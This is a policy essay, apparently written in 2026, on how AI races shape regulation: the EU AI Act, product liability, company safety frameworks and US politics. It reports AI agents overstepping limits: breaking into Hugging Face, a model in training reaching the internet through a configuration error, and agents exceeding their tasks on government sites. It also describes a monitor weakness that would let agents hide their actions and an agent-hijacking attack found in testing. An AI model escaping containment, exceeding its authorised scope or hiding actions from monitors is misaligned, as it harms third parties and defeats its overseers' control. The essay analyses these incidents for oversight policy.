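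I find the Commission's view plausible for a model about to go on sale in Europe, because its provider could hardly comply on release day without having managed the risks beforehand. I find it less plausible for a model the developer intends to use only internally. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. If it sides with the critics, the Act may delay releases in Europe without affecting the race inside the laboratories.

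#### The will to enforce

Benifei and others doubt that the AI Office has enough people. Agence Europe reports that it has about 140 staff, 40 of whom work on AI safety, while The New Indian Express puts the total at around 125. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission announced 38 more in July. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself.

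Fining American companies could also provoke political retaliation. After the Commission fined Google €890 million in July under a different law, President Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. International rivalry can weaken a safety law if it makes the government that wrote the law reluctant to enforce it. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, sees the race as a reason to act. She warned that tough global competition could lead companies to sell inadequately tested products, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

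### How competition changed the law

Much of the EU's AI Act concerns particular uses of AI, and its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers. Companies were due to comply with these duties from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

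When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said technical standards were late and many countries had not yet chosen their enforcement authorities. It also presented the changes as a way to cut companies' costs and make Europe more competitive. Civil-society groups saw the delay as a retreat under pressure from industry and the United States. Dozens of large European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked that July for a two-year pause.

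Both explanations are probably right. Companies cannot easily follow unfinished standards, and the Commission also openly gave competitiveness as a reason.

The Omnibus did not postpone the systemic-risk duties for general-purpose models. This may be because the high-risk rules affect thousands of European businesses, while the systemic-risk duties fall mostly on a few American companies. AP describes the EU as a distant third in the AI race, behind the United States and China. A government may find it easier to regulate a race in which few of its own companies compete, though the EU's position could change if Europe's investment in AI produces more competitors.

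#### The withdrawn liability directive

The Commission abandoned the AI Liability Directive it had proposed in 2022, which would have helped victims sue for negligence. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim showed that a developer had breached a relevant duty of care, a court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful behaviour, unless the developer proved otherwise.

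In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the directive, blamed industry lobbying. US Vice President JD Vance had criticised heavy AI regulation at a summit in Paris the same week as the announcement, but the timing does not prove that American pressure caused the withdrawal. Governments had disagreed about the proposal for years, and some businesses argued that the new product liability rules made it unnecessary.

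After the break-ins of 2026, Benifei and three other members of parliament said the withdrawal had left gaps in the law. The withdrawn proposal would have only partly filled them, because its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems and many frontier models are not sold as high-risk systems.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

Victims can still use the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and expressly treats software as a product, which American courts have mostly declined to do. Models released earlier stay under the old rules, but frontier developers replace their models so often that the new rules should cover most of what they sell within about a year.

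#### What a victim must show

The victim has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must also consider how people can be expected to use the product, and any ability it has to keep learning after its sale.

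Three rules make the proof easier:

1. If the victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect.
2. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. A breach of the AI Act might therefore help a victim win, though courts have yet to decide which of its duties count.
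3. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

Among other defences, a company in most EU countries can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge while the product was under its control. Frontier developers would struggle to use this defence for dangers they had publicly warned about, but they might have more success with a capability that no available test could have revealed.

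#### Which harms count

Any natural person who is harmed can sue, whether a customer or a bystander, but companies cannot. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used only for business, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial losses.

Suppose an AI agent causes €100 million of harm: €60 million to businesses whose systems it breaks into, €30 million in money stolen from individuals, and €10 million in injuries and damaged personal property. Under these limits, the product liability directive would make the developer pay for only the €10 million in injuries and property damage. Hugging Face could not have claimed under it, and neither could people who lost only money to Weil's phishing agent. They would have to rely on national negligence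 law, where the withdrawn AI liability directive might have helped them.

The directive sets no limit on total damages for the injuries it does cover. But it does not require developers to carry insurance, so the damages from a catastrophe could exceed what they can pay. It also provides only compensation, which excludes the punitive damages Weil proposes.

#### Who has to pay

The product liability directive treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer, so OpenAI would be responsible for a defect in ChatGPT. If another company built its own chatbot on an OpenAI model, the model would probably count as a component. If a defect in the model made the chatbot unsafe, a victim could then sue both companies and collect full compensation from either. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or authorised representative, which reduces the advantage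 of moving abroad. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is responsible for the software's defects.

A model that escapes during testing is a harder case, because a manufacturer is not liable for a product it never put on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of its product against its will. He asks whether it should be enough for an AI company to say it did not want the escape, or whether authorities should examine what it did to prevent it. If saying so is enough, a developer could owe less under the directive for an escape from a badly secured test than for a defect in a model it had tested carefully and sold.

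## Voluntary restraint before and after the Hugging Face attack

No American or European law clearly limits how fast a developer may train its next model, so the pace depends largely on what each company has promised. The leading developers have made such promises in their safety frameworks since 2023, but several promise less if their rivals are careless. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its most important training, and did so again in September.

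### Anthropic's conditional pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic's commitment to pause AI development applied regardless of what anyone else did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that under its original Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

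The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

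In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- The danger levels that were supposed to trigger new safeguards had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which proved neither that the risk was high nor that it was low. Longer laboratory studies took so long that newer models were available before they ended.
- Governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
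- Some safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

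The point about state hackers supports asking governments for help, but it does little to justify dropping the pledge. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop developing a dangerous model that it could not protect. It therefore removed the pledge just as it began to think that keeping it might require it to stop development.

The new policy still contains some promises to delay, but they depend on competitors:

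| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead in developing a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

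Anthropic does not promise to delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless. The race models predict the most pressure to cut safety in that situation.

The second promise resembles pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm holds back as long as the other does. But it applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every relevant competitor has strong safeguards. Suppose there are four such competitors, and each has an independent 80% chance of providing that evidence. The chance that all four do is only 41%. One careless company would release Anthropic from the promise, even if the other three were careful.

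A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and argued that the old text had made it perfectly clear when the company would pause. That is a fair reading of the text, but the old pledge was less firm than it sounded, because Anthropic could rewrite it at any time and later did.

The pledge had some effect while it lasted. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. By Anthropic's own account, the pledge pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company activated these filters in May 2025 and says they came at a reasonable cost. The experience therefore provides little evidence about whether a company would keep a promise that threatened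 its position in the race.

Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is also incomplete, because a lone pause could still reduce risk. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint reduces risk about a quarter as much as a common limit would.

### Following a careless rival

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. The company reasons that such a release would raise the risk to the world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce that risk. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that such a release had happened. It would also have to judge that lowering its safeguards did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

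The last condition stops OpenAI from undercutting a competitor, which is how safety collapses in the two-team race, but OpenAI could still lower its safety level after a competitor does. Suppose OpenAI has a safety level of 0.6 and a competitor cuts its own to 0.3. If OpenAI judged the added risk to be small, it could drop to just above 0.3, and if the competitor then went to 0.1, OpenAI could follow again. The least careful developer could thus lead every company with a similar clause to lower its safety level.

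The size of the added risk depends on the danger. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one unguarded model, so a second may make little difference. But the risk of an accident grows with each badly contained system. If each has an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of five escapes is about 5%. A competitor's carelessness is therefore a poor excuse for relaxing safeguards against a model that acts on its own.

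Google DeepMind makes roughly this distinction. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company considers other developers' public models when deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If those models are equally capable and have few safeguards, it judges that its own release adds little risk. It does not apply this reasoning to releasing models that could greatly speed up AI research. For both kinds of risk, though, it may accept a level of security against theft because other companies' security is no better.

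Google also writes that some of its safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". In an earlier version, Google warned that its own adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether others adopted similar ones. It has since removed that warning.

These clauses are common. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, published by GovAI, finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate that they compare their models' risks with those of competitors' models. It also points out that a company may not know enough about a rival's model to tell whether its safeguards are weaker. A developer that wants to move faster could easily assume that they are.

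*AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside assessment by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, concludes that company frameworks "have weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear rule about who decides.

State law may not make these promises any more binding. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice. California can fine OpenAI for violating that document, but perhaps not for departing from the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also keeps a separate framework for legal compliance.

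### The attack and the pauses

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring that model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It had focused its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, mainly employees' use of its best models and its largest training runs, but the attack came from outside those activities. Such misjudgements make it risky to leave precautions entirely to the developer's own estimate of the danger.

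OpenAI responded in several steps. Much of the response concerned reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model tries tasks, often using tools such as a web browser, and learns from the results.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | Stopped research runs in which its best models could execute code or use internet tools | The attack on Hugging Face |
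| 7 August | Decided that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | Preliminary test results |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused RL training of its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run | The attack, Astra's abilities and rapid research progress |
| 28 August | Restarted the largest run | New safety and security requirements |
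| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra | – |
| 20 September | Paused training of its most capable models | A model in training had reached the internet |
| 1 October | Resumed training | It had repaired the weaknesses it found |
| 18 November | Named GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back | It needed more time to meet its safety standards |

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the August slowdown as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total.

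OpenAI delayed Astra only briefly, releasing it 27 days after concluding that the model's cyber abilities might be critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test those abilities before release. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

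OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra is better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own work, Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour. OpenAI designed and ran this comparison itself. Even with half as many warnings per task, there could still be more incidents in total if people used Astra more than twice as much as its predecessor.

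Seventeen days after the release, another OpenAI model, a research model in training, exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI then had teams of its own agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their test environments, move between systems and reach the internet, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training after an 11-day pause.

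OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for longer. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, had reported that OpenAI was shelving a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still gave it as an example of a model the company was holding back. By then, OpenAI had been training its most capable models again for seven weeks. Holding back a finished model protects the public from it but does not necessarily slow work on the next one.

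After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic found that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic reported at the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It released a new Opus model in September.

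OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. They probably delayed its research by less than that, because the first covered only some training and OpenAI continued with smaller runs. Other burdens are permanent, however. OpenAI now requires AI systems to monitor its best models whenever they use tools in training or tests, and it estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power those models need to run. With a fixed amount of computing power, that leaves about 17% less for the monitored work. OpenAI also now trains its frontier models without live internet access. These burdens are better evidence of restraint than the pauses, since a company could make up for a two-week stop quite quickly.

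### What caused the pauses

OpenAI attributed the August measures to both the attack on Hugging Face and Astra's apparent cyber abilities. The company insisted it was not responding only to the attack, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It presented the changes as part of a wider tightening of standards as its models became more capable.

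The security work also determined how long the pauses lasted. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that teams could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements. OpenAI did not wait for its rivals to slow down or for alignment research in general to catch up. A pause that ends once engineers have fixed particular flaws will usually be short.

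OpenAI's earlier promise in its Preparedness Framework may have helped. The framework requires stronger safeguards during the development of a model with critical capabilities, even if nobody outside the company can use it. OpenAI applied stricter rules to Astra on the day it decided that the model might have reached this level. This is the best evidence so far that a voluntary framework can affect what happens inside a laboratory. The August statement does not mention the competitor clause, even though competing models were presumably still in training.

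OpenAI also had selfish reasons to act. Agents that escape from a test can damage the company's own systems as well as other people's, and a developer that cannot control its models will struggle to sell them. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the hazard to the firm itself was high enough to make slowing down worthwhile. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence of how a developer would respond to a danger that fell entirely on outsiders.

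Other explanations are inferences:

- **Fear of the law.** The European Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August, five days before OpenAI restricted work on Astra. A second break-in would also be easier for a court to call foreseeable, and so negligent. Both would be sensible reasons for caution, but OpenAI's August statement mentions neither.
- **Customers.** OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of them may have complained. But its business seems to have held up well in the quarter of the attack, so a loss of customers is unlikely to have forced its hand.
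- **Staff pressure.** Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency" about safety. A senior manager's remark to the press is not evidence that employees compelled the company to stop.
- **Political pressure.** The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*, an article on a Russian news site, notes that just before the September pause it had emerged that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their tasks on US government websites. This may have made the company more anxious to be seen to act, though OpenAI blamed the pause on the model that reached the internet.

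The incident and the security problems it exposed are enough to explain the pauses. The other pressures may have affected how quickly OpenAI acted or how much it disclosed, but nobody outside the company can tell yet.

### Amodei's appeal for a common pace

On 12 September 2026, nine days after Astra's release, Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to Mondaq, which publishes summaries by law firms. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that swarms of misaligned agents could do serious harm. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), three lawyers writing for Law360, describe the essay as a call to slow down deliberately until safety and alignment research can catch up.

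Amodei's proposal goes further than OpenAI's pauses, which lasted until the company had repaired its own systems. He wanted a lasting limit on speed, with coordination across the industry and between countries, and outside evaluators to check that companies kept their safety commitments. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all posted messages of support.

The four companies lose little by sending these messages, because none of them has to slow down before the others. Amodei's appeal is consistent with Anthropic's February decision to drop its unconditional pledge, but it also conveniently makes Anthropic's restraint depend on everyone else's.

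#### The antitrust problem

The companies could try to agree on a common pace, but antitrust law limits agreements between competitors. Suppose three developers agreed to release nothing for six months. They might need the time to fix dangerous flaws, or they might just want to spend less on competing while customers kept paying for old models. An outsider would struggle to tell which. Even an agreement made for safety would delay better products, and customers could challenge it in court.

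A company can lawfully decide on its own to be careful, and Anthropic can promise to match careful rivals without consulting them. But a joint timetable with shared information about training runs and a penalty for cheating would require the companies to deal with each other directly, so Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to let competitors coordinate on safety.

Governments could grant the waiver, which would remove a legal obstacle but leave each company free to refuse the agreement or leave it later. Or they could impose a limit themselves, which would require no agreement between companies and allow none to opt out. The waiver would be enough only if companies voluntarily kept to a common pace once they had agreed on it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they would not do so at low hazards.

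#### Digging a moat

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. He said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He warned that this could amount to "moat digging", or making it harder for new competitors to enter the market.

The leading companies would gain from a limit. They could afford compliance more easily than a start-up could, and they could earn more from each model before replacing it. Their support for a limit is therefore weak evidence that it would benefit the public.

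How much a limit protects incumbents depends on its design. Suppose the leading developer's capability is 100 points and a newcomer's is 60. If nobody may improve by more than 5 points a year, the leader can keep its 40-point lead. If instead nobody may go beyond 100 until safety research has caught up, the newcomer can draw level. Such a ceiling would answer much of Ferguson's objection and apply only to the most dangerous models, though the leading companies would presumably like it less.

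Independent evaluators would help too. If the leading developers decided whether a newcomer was safe enough, they could use safety as an excuse to exclude it. A public body would have less reason to do so, though the companies could still lobby it. The objection is a good reason to keep any waiver narrow and to stop the companies from policing one another, but it does not show that the race is safe at its present speed.

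### Testing before release

AI companies already invite outside evaluators to test some frontier models before release. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks online, and later found two unknown security flaws in the released version. CAISI combined these flaws with a method of hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using and impersonate its user on websites.

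OpenAI's engineers had missed those flaws, and an outside expert team found them at little cost to the company. The flaws endangered OpenAI's own customers, and a developer has good reason to welcome a test that finds such problems. It has less reason to welcome one that might delay an important release by several weeks, particularly if the danger is to other people.

Anthropic decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to AISI for testing before release, which Mondaq describes as a first for a major model. AISI had no power to require the testing. News of the decision came at about the time Amodei was calling for outside evaluators across the industry. Mondaq gives no reason for it. Anthropic may have been in a hurry, objected to the terms, or considered the model too similar to one AISI had already tested, so the episode is not evidence that competition was to blame.

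If testing remains voluntary, developers that submit their models take on a burden that their rivals can avoid. OpenAI has suggested that Britain adopt AI-specific rules with a central role for AISI. A British parliamentary committee also recommended in September that the institute have a basis in law. Legislation could require every developer to allow tests before selling a model in Britain, although the government had not yet published a bill for consultation.

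### The White House Accord

Later in September, Altman, Amodei and Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, as did the heads of Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the accord consists largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, and leaves open the possibility of regulation later. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry.

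The accord improves on the companies' separate frameworks in one respect. Several direct rivals accepted the same broad commitments at the same time, so none had to go first. But Chinese developers did not sign, and signatories face no legal penalty for breaking their commitments. The accord also sets no limit on the speed of development, so Gan does not expect it to slow the race.

Audits could nevertheless make a later limit easier to enforce, if auditors can see unreleased models and report on them. A 2026 pilot review of OpenAI gives some idea of their value. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organisations that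 it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

That review found a serious problem that the company might otherwise have missed, but it depended on the company's cooperation throughout. An auditor under the accord would depend on cooperation too, since nobody can force a signatory to grant access, fix a flaw or let the auditor check the repair. More powerful models are also harder to oversee because it is harder to understand why they act as they do, Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP.

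California's law could indirectly give the accord some force, but only if a signatory included its promise of an external audit in its published safety framework, which it does not have to do.

Little public evidence shows what the companies have done to carry out the accord. In early December, AP described the promised audits but did not report that any company had completed one. Two months is a short time for a new audit scheme, and companies may have begun work without announcing it. AP also found it unclear how much oversight the companies would accept in practice. The accord has no deadline or penalty, so a company could do very little and still claim to be honouring it.

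## Competition with China and US willingness to regulate

President Donald Trump signed the accord, but he has resisted binding rules for the same companies. AP reports that he sees the AI industry as critical for global competition and as an engine of the American stock market. Many other American politicians also worry about competition. They argue that the United States will fall behind its rivals, usually meaning China, if it regulates AI before they do.

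Governments face the same pressure to race as companies. A government that slows its own developers gives up some of their lead, while the rival government gives up nothing. How much that matters depends on the rule and the size of the lead. In September 2026, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated that the leading closed American models were just over four months ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Many of these open-weight models are Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

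If a reporting law slowed American developers by 1%, they would lose about four days of their lead over Chinese developers in a year. A three-month halt to training would erase most of that lead if Chinese developers continued at full speed. Competition with China is therefore a much stronger argument against limiting the pace of development than against requiring developers to publish a safety framework.

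### From Biden's order to Utah

Soon after taking office in January 2025, Trump repealed an executive order by President Joe Biden that had required AI companies to report basic safety information. A few days later, he told federal officials to change policies that might inhibit AI development. In July, the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the idea of a race with China is central to this turn against regulation.

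The plan opens by saying that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, though that sentence doesn't name China. Vice President JD Vance did name it, warning that if America paused to work on safety, it could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said in May 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations".

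Cruz then led an attempt to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Advertisements for the moratorium warned against letting China "get the upper hand". Despite these warnings, the Senate, including nearly all Republicans, voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to drop the moratorium from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

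Trump turned to executive power instead, ordering the attorney general in December 2025 to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, said the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

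An administration can put pressure on a state even without that authority. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 before any court had ruled. Butler's group said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits gave Colorado a reason to change the law, though there may have been others.

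In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to make the AI race a legal test for state laws. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) quotes its demand that state laws must not "act contrary to the United States' national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". Under that test, a state law could be unacceptable for slowing developers, however much harm it prevented. The White House also opposed creating a new federal body to make general rules for AI. Under this plan, Congress would have removed state rules and done little to replace them for catastrophic risks.

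#### The letter against HB 286

Utah's bill HB 286 closely resembled the California law already in force. It used much the same thresholds, required a public safety plan and set the same 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. It would also have let whistleblowers sue. Its main addition was a child protection plan for popular chatbots.

On 12 February 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which it considered "an unfixable bill". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, has since said he withdrew it.

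Those words contain no reason, so they are better evidence that the White House is hostile to state laws than that it fears China. They also fit the China argument poorly, because a large developer had to publish a safety framework for California anyway, and publishing one in Utah as well would hardly have slowed it down.

#### Selling chips to China

Chip policy is another reason to doubt that the race with China fully explains US reluctance to regulate AI. In the same month as the order against state laws, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped.

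If a lead of a few months were valuable enough to rule out safety reports, it would be odd to sell China the hardware it most needs to catch up. One could defend both policies by arguing that America gains when Chinese companies depend on its chips. A simpler explanation is that the administration generally favoured what the American technology industry wanted, and found the China argument useful when it supported the same policies.

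### What moved the other way

Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited international competition twice in seven weeks, first to argue against separate state AI laws and then to argue for guardrails. In June 2026, she backed a draft federal AI law and said that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, she said that such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors" and that guardrails were necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries", according to a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

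Houchin supported federal safety duties both before and after the attack, but the attack changed which danger she talked about. Cruz changed his position more. In May 2025 he warned against burdening developers, and by September 2026 he was negotiating a bill that would require them to guard against catastrophes.

Some developers also asked for rules. Anthropic gave members of Congress its own draft bill, and AP reports that many AI leaders saw a role for governments in supervising development. Their support made it harder to claim that any regulation would cripple the industry, though companies prefer rules they have helped to write.

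#### The midterm elections

Voters then gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that political groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) says the combined 56% covered both AI and data centres. It also reports that voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

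The poll is weaker evidence about AI safety than the 56% suggests. Voters could call several issues "major", and the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. Three-quarters of voters would oppose a new data centre in their own community, but they may be worried about their electricity bills or their jobs, which a law on catastrophic risk would not address.

Other surveys asked about AI more directly. In a September poll by AP and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Earlier in the year, 65% of respondents, and 53% of Republicans, told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate it (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Neither question asked what people would give up for slower development, or whether they would still want it if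 China did not slow down.

Fiefia's career is slight evidence that a Republican can survive a dispute with the White House over AI. Four months after the letter, he beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, though local issues may explain much of that margin. He plans to introduce his bill again.

### Three federal proposals

Three proposals would put duties on frontier developers and displace some state laws. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House in July 2026. Senate majority leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating the second, a Senate bill, and Anthropic wrote the third.

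| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Safety frameworks that meet federal minimum requirements, yearly audits, incident reports; outside assessment of the largest developers | Design products with the aim of preventing catastrophes | Risk tests, safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection, regular outside reviews |
| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary, for up to 90 days at a time | The government, subject to challenge in federal court | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
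| General limit on speed | No | None reported | No |
| State laws displaced | Duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | State AI laws, to an extent not yet published | Some laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

#### The FRONTIER Act

The House bill has three tiers. All developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about new models. Those that have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must also have a safety framework and a yearly audit. Those that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion must also hire a federally licensed verification organisation to judge whether their precautions are good enough.

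The second tier depends partly on spending, so it covers some companies that the state laws largely exempt. The start-up in the earlier example, with $400 million in revenue, would need a framework and an audit if it had spent $2 billion on AI.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, also defines a reportable incident more broadly than those states do. It counts loss of control over a model even if nobody is hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would very likely have been reportable, which was doubtful under California's law.

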